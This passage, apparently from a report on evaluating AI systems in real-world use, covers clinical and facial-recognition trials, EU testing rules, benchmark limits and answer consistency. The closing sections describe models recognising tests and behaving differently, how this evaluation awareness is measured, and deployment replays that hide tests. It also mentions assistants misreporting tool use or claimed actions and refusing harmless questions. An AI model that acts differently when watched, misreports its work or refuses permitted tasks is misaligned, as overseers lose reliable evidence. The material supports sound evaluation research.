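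Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right ones into wrong ones. Two rates describe how well they used the advice:

- When the physician was wrong and the model right, the physician adopted the model's answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%).
- When the physician was right and the model wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%).

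A perfect user would score 100% on both measures. Someone who always followed the model would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse.

The sources made both good and bad advice more persuasive. Physicians who thought a source supported a wrong answer kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may have been more plausible to begin with. Still, a provider that shows users explanations or sources has good reason to test whether they make users less critical.

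### Designing a test of the person and the tool

For the lesion tool, the outcome to measure is the referral, since patients benefit only if the GP acts. Suppose the tool flags a share *s* of melanomas, and GPs refer a share *a* of the melanomas it flags and *b* of those it misses. Then

joint sensitivity = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Say that GPs without the tool refer 85% of melanomas and that the tool flags 92%. (These figures and those in the table are invented.)

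| How GPs respond | Flagged melanomas referred | Missed melanomas referred | All melanomas referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust flags, and still use their own judgement | 97% | 40% | 92% |
| Doubt some flags, and still use their own judgement | 90% | 40% | 86% |
| Doubt some flags, and relax when there is none | 90% | 10% | 84% |

The model is equally good in every row, but patients in the last row would be better off without it. Testers should also calculate the joint specificity.

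Participants should be GPs and nurses with varied experience, including some who dislike new software. Volunteers from a digital health conference would probably use the tool better than most. Participants should get the same instructions and training as a paying practice, with no engineer in the room to help.

The test should cover the whole job, from taking the picture to deciding on referral, within a normal appointment and with the usual interruptions. Testers can't ask a patient with melanoma to be photographed by 40 GPs, so they may need two sessions, one in which staff photograph volunteers' harmless moles and another in which they decide about stored cases with known diagnoses. The prevalence of melanoma among the cases affects how GPs behave as well as the predictive values. At a prevalence of 2%, a GP who works through 100 cases sees about two melanomas. If half the cases were melanomas,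 the test would need fewer GPs, but they would soon learn to expect cancer and might be more alert than in ordinary practice.

**Control group.** Testers can randomly assign GPs to work with or without the tool, or have each GP do some cases with it and others without it, in random order. The control group should follow the current procedure, as in Bean and colleagues' study, where it searched the internet. Chanda and colleagues had the same people answer before and after seeing the advice. This needs fewer participants, but some of the improvement could come from a second look at the question.

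For the threshold, the provider can require both a minimum joint sensitivity and an improvement over the control group. Adding GPs usually gives more information than adding cases for each GP, just as adding practices usually gives more than adding photographs from each practice.

Over-reliance on a good tool is hard to measure because the tool is rarely wrong. In a test with 300 melanomas, a tool with 92% sensitivity misses about 24. Testers can add cases the tool gets wrong, but if they add too many, participants will notice and stop trusting it.

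Testers should also repeat part of the test after some months of use, once the novelty has worn off. Mondal and Bhardwaj distinguish what people can do with an AI system from what they can do without it after using it for a while. If GPs who have used the lesion tool for a year refer fewer melanomas when it is switched off, a practice needs to know that before a network failure makes the tool unavailable. Finding out whether patients live longer requires a trial in real practice, not a staged test.

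### Can simulated users replace real ones?

Tests with real users are slow and expensive, and a provider can't easily repeat them after every update. A *user simulator*, usually a language model instructed to play the user, can hold thousands of conversations overnight. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) gives cost, scale and repeatability as the main reasons to use one.

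Simulated users have so far been poor substitutes for real ones. Bean and colleagues reran their study with 300 simulated conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did, and their scores across scenarios were unrelated to people's scores. Their scores for choosing a course of action were weakly related to people's, but all ten simulated patients usually succeeded or failed together.

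*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely frustrated or ambiguous, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones, so a provider can't correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount.

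*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes simulators that were trained on real users' conversations rather than told to "act like a user". These were more realistic and exposed weaknesses that friendlier simulators had missed. The survey also reports that simulators imitate some demographic and dialect groups better than others, so they may be least reliable for the users whom testers find hardest to recruit.

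A simulated user can sound natural and still approve work that a real user would reject. As with simulated photographs, a provider should first compare results from simulated and real users on each task. It can then use the simulator to look for new problems between releases, and test with real users again after a major change or before claiming that the system meets its threshold.

### NIST's ARIA programme

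NIST combines several kinds of test in Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme it launched in 2024. ARIA has three levels:

| Level | What testers do | Possible version for the lesion tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Check claimed abilities and safeguards with prepared inputs | Run it on stored photographs |
| Red teaming | Try to make the system break its rules or cause harm | Try to get a melanoma past it |
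| Field testing | Observe people using the system as they normally would | Watch GPs and nurses use it |

The pilot used simple language model applications. In one scenario, the application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot. Prepared questions can show whether such a safeguard exists, and red teamers can find out how hard it is to defeat. Only field testing can show how often ordinary users get spoilers without trying to.

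Testers in the field still need to define what to look for. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) proposes starting with the concerns of people where the system is used and turning each into behaviour that testers can observe. In one example, a school worries that teachers will defer to a chatbot, so testers look for changes in how teachers review its material. The researchers acknowledge that many teams could not afford to run such studies alone, and call for shared methods and support. A small company with one product could realistically start with a few days of watching nurses in two or three practices.

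## Trials in real settings

Watching nurses for a few days can reveal a problem, but not how often it happens or whether patients are better off with the tool. To find out, the provider has to try the tool on cases from ordinary work. Some ways of doing this put patients at much greater risk than others, so it makes sense to start with the safest and use riskier ones only for questions that the safer ones leave unanswered.

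### From past cases to random assignment

Replaying past cases is the safest option because it can't affect anyone's care. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on earlier breast X-rays of 429 Swedish women. All had *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening has found nothing and before the next one is due. Replays are also an easy way to compare versions. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of one model gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the older version, but did no better on interval cancers. However, a replay can use only the cases somebody kept, and even if a model marks the right spot on an old image, a radiologist might not have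 acted on the mark.

In a *silent trial*, the system runs on live cases while staff work as usual without acting on its outputs. A silent trial of the lesion tool would include the blurred photographs that nobody normally keeps, and would show whether the tool still works at busy times such as Monday mornings. The provider has to connect the tool to the practices' software and follow patients for months. The tool may also flag a melanoma that the GP has dismissed. It would be unethical to leave that flag unread until the trial ends, so a specialist should review flagged cases within days, along with a random sample of unflagged ones.

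In a supervised pilot, staff at a few sites see the AI's outputs while the provider watches closely and is ready to stop the pilot. This can show what staff do with the outputs, but it takes a lot of their time and exposes patients to the tool's mistakes. Breast screening researchers have limited that risk by adding AI without removing any human check. In a study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result. Images with a high AI score then went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged them.

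Pilots tend to make a system look better than it would in ordinary use, because the practices that volunteer may have keen GPs and new cameras, and an engineer may fix problems within the hour. In a staged release, the provider adds sites in steps, which brings in ordinary practices and enough patients to reveal rarer faults. But a fault can also harm more people before anyone notices it. Comparing referrals before and after the release can also be misleading, for instance if patients show their GPs more moles in summer.

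Only a randomised trial deals properly with differences between people who use an AI tool and people who don't, because chance decides who uses it. It is usually the slowest and most expensive option. It also needs careful design, because a GP who used a tool for assessing lesions with half of their patients might apply what they learned from it to the other half. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning GPs or whole practices instead of patients, but they then need more patients for the same precision.

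### MASAI: AI in breast screening

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each woman's images. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one in which AI scored the images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists spot cancers.

The first results, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, covered 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that chance could just about explain. A later analysis put the figures at 6.4 and 5.0, with 44% less reading work for radiologists, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. But neither analysis could show how many cancers the two procedures had missed. For that, the researchers had to wait up to two years for interval cancers to appear.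 Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported the final results in January 2026:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI procedure narrowly passed as non-inferior. It would have failed with a margin of 15%. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes 1.

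The gain in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. But sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began, so harmless cancers are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

MASAI is about as good as evidence for a medical AI system gets, but it took nearly five years from the first participant to the final results. It tested version 1.7 of the software, the older of the two in the replay study above. A hospital that buys a newer version has to rely partly on replays to judge whether the trial's results still apply.

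### Penda Health: a language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no concern, yellow for advice and red for a serious problem. The officer must acknowledge a red result before continuing.

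Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the staged release of an AI tool across nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and ran it for the others without showing them its output. During the first month, which served as a pilot, staff who sat in with clinicians found that heavy simultaneous use had made the tool very slow, a problem earlier testing had missed. Engineers then cut the average wait to under three seconds.

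At first, showing clinicians the alerts made little difference. In both the silent half and the half that saw the alerts, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked against colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

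Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. But these figures come from the coaching period, and in the first month treatment errors were only 4% lower, which could be chance. The study therefore measured the tool together with an unusual amount of staff attention, and a clinic that bought only the software might gain much less.

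The physicians also rated the care from written records, so a tool that prompts fuller notes could improve the ratings without improving the care. Patients' own reports could have helped settle this, but about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that means little with so much data missing. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

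*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a separate randomised trial that enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025 and followed up nearly all of them. The officers had no extra incentives to use the AI tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

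The trial could have missed a modest benefit, since there were only about 100 failures in each group. Researchers also lost track of 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group, which matters when there are so few failures. They would have needed over 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions.

Experts again rated notes from the AI group more highly. They also judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians rejected 23% of the alerts completely. Individual patients may still benefit a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinical officer credited the tool with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in a baby. But a company that had tested only the quality of notes would have been wrong to advertise that the tool improved patients' health.

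### Live facial recognition in British streets

Police use live facial recognition to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports a National Physical Laboratory test of NEC's software for two British police forces. During five police deployments in London and Cardiff in summer 2022, 405 volunteers walked past the cameras among crowds of about 132,000 people. Testers later ran the saved video against a watchlist containing the volunteers and 178,000 other faces, so no officer could stop anyone because of the test.

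Trials of facial recognition on real streets exposed problems that tests on portraits would not. On the busiest day, the software recognised volunteers taller than 170 cm 91% of the time but shorter ones only 77%, probably because other people blocked the view of them. In Cardiff, the cameras failed at 33°C.

The dispute is about the match threshold, which sets how similar two faces must be to trigger an alert. The table shows how the threshold affected the results at one group of settings. White volunteers made 45% of the walks, Black volunteers 29% and Asian volunteers 26%.

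| Match threshold | Volunteers recognised | Asian people falsely matched | Black people falsely matched | White people falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 (default) | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, the difference between ethnic groups was statistically significant. Mansfield found no significant difference at 0.60 and recommended that police use that threshold or a higher one. This finding supports the police statement in Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) that some settings produce no statistically significant difference. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, Mansfield told MPs that he believed police did not use the low thresholds.

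An academic who had led an independent review rejected the stronger claim that the study showed the system was free of bias, according to Briefly's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition*. With face detection adjusted, the software falsely matched seven volunteers at a threshold of 0.60, none of them White. If everyone were equally at risk, the chance that none would be White is about 0.55⁷, or 1.5%. That calculation overstates the evidence because it groups Asian and Black volunteers together after the results are known. Still, seven people are far too few to establish equal treatment. The test supports the advice to avoid low thresholds much more strongly than the claim of no bias.

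The recognition rate at a threshold of 0.60 was 85% at first. It rose to the headline figure of 89% after testers adjusted the face detection settings and ran the same video again, which is a form of tuning on the test set. The test also left out the officers who decide whether to act on an alert.

Later tests have covered other products. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) evaluated the Cognitec software that searches still images in the Police National Database. Police and crime commissioners said the results revealed an "in-built bias" and that police had deployed the software without adequate safeguards, DIGIT reports. Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to Biometric Update's *National Physical Laboratory*. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) has since tested Corsight's live system with the same method and data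 set as the NEC study, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*. Reusing them makes the products easier to compare, but the video still comes from five sunny days in 2022.

### The EU's rules for real-world testing

The AI Act generally doesn't apply to testing before release, but it makes an exception for tests in real-world conditions. Such tests are optional under Article 9(7), and Article 60 regulates those that take place before a high-risk system goes on the market. The text reproduced by Osborne Clarke sets these main conditions:

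- **Plan and approval.** The provider submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval.
- **Registration.** The provider registers the test under an EU-wide identification number. Tests in law enforcement, migration and border control go in a section of the database that the public can't see.
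- **Time limit.** The test may last six months. The provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- **Consent.** Under Article 61, people must agree freely beforehand, after learning about the test's purpose, its length and their rights. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for their data to be deleted.
- **Reversibility.** It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's outputs effectively.
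- **Incidents.** The provider must report serious incidents and reduce the danger immediately, or else suspend or end the test. It is liable for damage under the ordinary rules.

Police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, the test and its outcome must not harm the people involved, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards. A British-style test that kept video of bystanders for later evaluations would therefore be difficult to repeat in the EU.

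Penda's randomised trial enrolled patients for twelve weeks and would have fitted easily within the time limit. MASAI took 20 months to enrol its participants, so a trial like it would have to use a product already on the market, as MASAI did. Consent affects who takes part. In Penda's staged release, the study excluded 22% of otherwise eligible visits because patients had not signed the general consent form.

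A GP can disregard the lesion tool's answer, but this protects patients less than it seems to. If the GP trusts the tool and sends a patient with melanoma home, the resulting months of delay are irreversible.

In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus extended Article 60, which had covered only the uses in Annex III, to products in Section A of Annex I, including medical devices such as the lesion tool. Medical device law still applies to such tests. The Omnibus also added Article 60a, which lets member states set up testing frameworks for Section B products, such as vehicles and machinery. According to the text from the Future of Life Institute, these frameworks must include most of the conditions in Article 60, but not registration or reversibility. Leaving out reversibility is understandable, since a car's movements can't be undone, but it removes a safeguard where mistakes can be fatal.

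A provider can also test in a *regulatory sandbox* under Article 57, where an authority supervises development and testing for a limited period under an agreed plan. The authority gives the provider guidance and a final report, and authorities and notified bodies must view the report favourably when they assess the product. A provider that follows the plan and the guidance in good faith can't be fined under the AI Act for infringements, though it remains liable for damage. Every member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, either its own or one shared with other countries. The final report could help a small company considerably, but it can't replace test results, especially if the authority that wrote it also helped design the test.

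### Should the public be part of the test?

The best argument for testing unproven systems on the public is that refusing only postpones the risk until release. If nobody tries the lesion tool on real patients before then, its first customers' patients will take that risk in larger numbers, probably without a plan or anyone counting mistakes. Laboratory tests did not reveal the slow responses in Nairobi. Delay also harms patients, because existing practice also leads to mistakes. The standard procedure in MASAI, for example, missed about a quarter of cancers.

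Opponents can reply that a company has no right to improve its product in ways that harm people who never agreed to help. Unlike a patient offered a place in a medical trial, a pedestrian can hardly refuse to encounter a driverless car or a camera in Oxford Street. Mistakes may mainly affect groups that already have reason to distrust the authorities. A trial can also make a technology seem accepted before anyone has decided whether to allow it. Independent testing doesn't settle that question. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required* (2023) welcomed the NPL's work but called for more oversight of police use.

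The case for a live trial is strong when people can refuse, another safeguard remains in place and safer tests can't answer the question. The lesion tool could meet all three conditions if GPs kept examining every patient themselves. People can less easily refuse live facial recognition. The NPL avoided much of this problem by counting matches only for volunteers, but saved video of volunteers can't show how officers treat a stranger after a false alert. At a threshold of 0.60 with a watchlist of 10,000, Mansfield's figures imply about five false alerts for every 30,000 passers-by, and a trial of the whole system would mean letting officers act on them.

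## Testing general-purpose models and agents for a particular use

The lesion tool has one job, so its provider can list the patients, cameras and mistakes that matter. A *general-purpose model* such as GPT, Claude or Gemini has too many uses for anyone to write such a list or build a test set that represents them all. One customer uses it to check a contract and another to summarise a patient's notes. But a company that builds a product on such a model can give the product an intended purpose and test it for that purpose.

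Suppose the provider of the lesion tool adds an assistant for referral letters. Once a GP decides to refer a patient, a language model bought from another company reads the GP's notes, looks up the patient's medicines, drafts a letter to the dermatologist and files it for the GP to sign. The assistant is an *agent*, meaning a system in which a model works through several steps and uses software tools. The assistant and all figures for it are invented.

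### Why a benchmark score is not enough

Suppliers usually publish their models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *evaluation gap* for the difference between performance in tests before release and performance in the real world. Many benchmarks don't measure the skill they are meant to measure, for example because a model can answer multiple-choice questions using a shortcut. Even a sound benchmark may not predict what happens with real users, and no set of tests can cover every way a general-purpose model might fail.

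Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models further to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. A company that adjusts a model's tone for its customers could therefore make it less accurate without noticing any change in its benchmark scores.

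A benchmark's grades can also differ from people's judgements of the same work. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code and passes if automated tests then succeed. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four people who maintain three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them who or what had written each one.

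The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68% to allow for reviewers' inconsistency. After this correction, approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the original problem.

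METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a programmer would normally revise a rejected change. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Newer models have been tested on FrontierCode, a benchmark that the company Cognition released in June 2026. AI Beat (2026) reports that maintainers wrote its grading criteria to reflect whether they would accept the code. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the hardest tasks, with 13.4%, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026). That figure can't be compared with METR's because the tasks are much harder. Stronger models have come out since. In a review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world ability, since agents had rarely done as well in real use.

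A benchmark can still help a company decide which two or three models to try. After that it needs its own test.

### Turning a general model into something testable

The company should first narrow the purpose until somebody could say whether a result is right. For example, "Helps GPs with paperwork" is too broad to test, but "Drafts dermatology referral letters for adults, in English, from notes the GP has written, for the GP to check and sign" is specific enough. Some GPs will ask for something else, such as a diagnosis, so the company should also decide how the assistant should respond. If it is supposed to decline, the test needs to include such requests.

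What the company tests has to be the whole assembly:

- the model, in a stated version and with stated settings
- the *prompt*, meaning the standing instructions the company gives it
- the tools it can use, such as a search of the patient's record
- its permissions, such as whether it may change the record or only read it
- the data it draws on

A change to any of these can change the result. Permissions deserve particular care because they limit how much damage a mistake can do. An assistant that can only read one patient's record can't alter another patient's, so removing an unnecessary permission may take less work than testing whether the model misuses it. Testers should give the assistant the permissions it will have in use, but on a copy of the record system. They should then inspect the copy, since the assistant may report that it has filed a letter when it hasn't.

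Tasks should come from real work. The company could ask practices for a random sample of past referrals, with the notes as they stood when the GP wrote the letter, so that the notes include nothing from the dermatologist's reply.

Medical notes are also among the most private kinds of data. The practices need a legal basis for using them, and should replace names, addresses and dates with invented ones before testers see the notes. Replacing these details is better than deleting them, because the letter assistant will have to handle them in real use. If possible, the test should run on the practices' own systems so that the notes never leave, and the model's supplier should agree not to keep the notes or train on them.

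The grading could follow METR's study. Dermatologists could read the assistant's letters mixed with letters by GPs, without knowing which are which, and decide whether each is good enough to act on. If they accept 72% of the assistant's letters and 75% of the GPs', the assistant's acceptance rate is close to the GPs'. The dermatologists should record serious errors separately, because a letter with the wrong medicine in it is worse than a clumsily written one. A language model can grade thousands of letters more cheaply, but only after the company has checked its grades against the dermatologists' on a sample.

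The company has to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model, and it may have little warning. During the work on a benchmark described below, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A newer model is usually better on average, but it may be worse at one job or respond differently to a prompt tuned for the old one. Where the supplier allows it, the company should keep using the same version and switch only after running the same tasks on the new one. It should compare the two versions' results on each letter as well as their averages.

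### What suppliers must hand over under Article 25

A company needs some help from the supplier to do all this. Article 25 of the AI Act covers two situations, and the Digital Omnibus rewrote the relevant parts in 2026.

In one, a company takes an existing AI system that isn't high-risk, such as a general chatbot, and changes its intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The company then becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties, and the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that particular system. But the original provider must cooperate closely. Under the new Article 25(2), in the text from the Future of Life Institute, this includes, where relevant:

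- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies with the Act
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. The provider can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of use, so a company should read those terms before it builds anything.

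In the other situation, the company builds its own high-risk system and buys a model or other component for it. This is closer to the case of the letter assistant, assuming the assistant forms part of the lesion tool. Article 25(4) requires the company and the supplier to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the company needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if anyone can download the model. It is hard to see how a small company would get a written agreement from a developer whose model it downloaded.

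Article 25(4) leaves the details to the agreement and does not mention notice of changes. The company should still ask for notice, and for a period in which it can keep using the old version. A small company may have little power to negotiate with a large supplier, but it can cite the legal duty. The Commission now has the power to limit requirements for medical devices, including these duties.

### Success once and success every time

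Language models can give different answers to the same request, so one successful run proves little. If an assistant succeeds 95% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is

0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

For a 95% chance of eight successes in a row, each run would have to succeed 99.4% of the time.

Runs are often not independent, because some tasks are harder than others. For example, two assistants could both succeed on 95% of runs in different ways. One might have a 95% chance of success with every letter. The other might always succeed with 95% of letters and always fail with the rest, perhaps those for patients who take many medicines.

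| | Same letter, eight runs all right | Eight different letters all right |
|---|---|---|
| Every letter has a 95% chance | 66% | 66% |
| 95% of letters always succeed, 5% always fail | 95% | 66% |

The first column is an average over all letters. In general, if *p*ᵢ is the chance of success on task *i*, then

average of *p*ᵢᵏ ≥ (average of *p*ᵢ)ᵏ

so a calculation that assumes independence gives the lowest possible figure for *k* successes on the same task. The second column assumes that letters arrive at random. A practice with many elderly patients would do worse with the second assistant than the table suggests.

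Steps within a task can also depend on each other. If the letter assistant opens the wrong patient's record at the start, everything after that is wrong too. But an agent may also correct an early mistake later in the task. Multiplying the success rates of separate steps is therefore a poor substitute for running the whole task and checking the result.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency in 18 recent models. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same problem. Every model answered each question six times, and the researchers used the results to calculate the chance of four correct answers in a row. The column for independent runs below is the first column raised to the fourth power.

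| Model | Right on one try | Four in a row, if runs were independent | Four in a row, measured | All four versions right, four times each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 91.5% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 87.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 76.1% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 31.3% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever changed its answer from right to wrong. Most of its failures were on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. GPT-6 Luna was much less predictable, though still more consistent than it would be if its runs were independent.

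Across different versions of a problem, failures were much closer to independent. The top 12 models were only 2 to 8 percentage points more likely to get all four versions right than they would have been if failures on those versions were unrelated. A company that tests one wording a hundred times can therefore learn almost exactly how the assistant handles that wording and still be wrong about how it will handle another.

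This affects how a company should spend its testing budget. The earlier formula for photographs from the same practice also applies to repeated runs of the same task. If the correlation between runs of the same letter is 0.8, six runs on each of 100 letters give about as much information as 120 independent runs, while two runs on each of 300 letters give about as much as 333. Two or three runs per letter, on many letters, is usually a good compromise, with more runs for tasks where a mistake would be serious.

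Results also depend on a model's settings. When GPT-6.2 Astra was set to reason less before answering, its figure in the last column fell from 92% to 74%, while Gemini 4 Neon's hardly changed. A company that tests a model at the highest setting and then lowers it in deployment to save money has tested a different system from the one it uses. Refusals can lower results too. Claude Opus 5.5 lost about four points in the last column because it refused to answer on 1.6% of runs, although the questions were harmless.

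These percentages are not error rates for everyday work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrong, and the models they tested had no tools. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which a letter assistant may never have to look at. The researchers were from Google and used a Google model to grade the answers, but OpenAI's models scored highest, and a check with a rival company's model found that only 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been right.

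### Models that recognise a test

A test may also mislead because the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. According to OpenAI, this has already affected the results of tests that check whether models behave as their developers intend. It probably has little effect on how the letter assistant words a letter, but it could matter more if testers wanted to know whether the assistant would open records it has no reason to read.

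The simplest way to measure *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell tests from real use, is to show the model the record of a conversation and ask which of the two it came from. In 2025, Needham and colleagues did this with nine leading models and 1,000 records from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents' work, where 0.5 would be guessing.

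Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 records. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each of the three companies' model families outperformed the older ones. They also found that using one fixed set of questions for all models understated some models' scores by up to 0.08. Scores also depended on which model had written the replies in the real conversations, so a study that mixes sources carelessly can rank models in the wrong order.

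Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can tell when prompted, but not whether it would consider the question on its own, and it might not answer honestly. Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses anything the model doesn't write down. If they have access to the model's internal signals, they can examine those instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on internal signals could tell test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7.

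The *system cards* that developers publish with new models now report on whether the models recognise tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal signals largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on behaviour had so far been modest. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 again describes the rates of test awareness as significant, and adds that the models did not always put this awareness into words. A good result is weaker evidence if the model could easily tell that it was being tested and nobody has checked its behaviour in real use. The result may still be right, since a model may behave the same whether or not it recognises the test.

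### Replaying real conversations

One remedy is to build the test from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers there take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Other models then grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers grade real replies in the same way to see whether the test's forecast was right.

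The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats and business customers, removed identifying information automatically beforehand, and published only totals. These safeguards mean the results describe only the users and conversations that remain.

The replays were much harder to recognise as tests than conventional tests were. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real conversations. It classified 99% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, apparently because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

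The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, they were usually right about whether it would rise or fall. But across all 20 kinds, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst error was for using a web browser as a calculator and presenting the result as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

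Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the real service, rather than from changes in what users asked. That is encouraging, since engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict users. Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on the world, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. For coding agents, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the code as it stood at the time and examples of past responses. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the imitating model didn't have the code or the examples, the imitation was chosen only 11.6% of the time.

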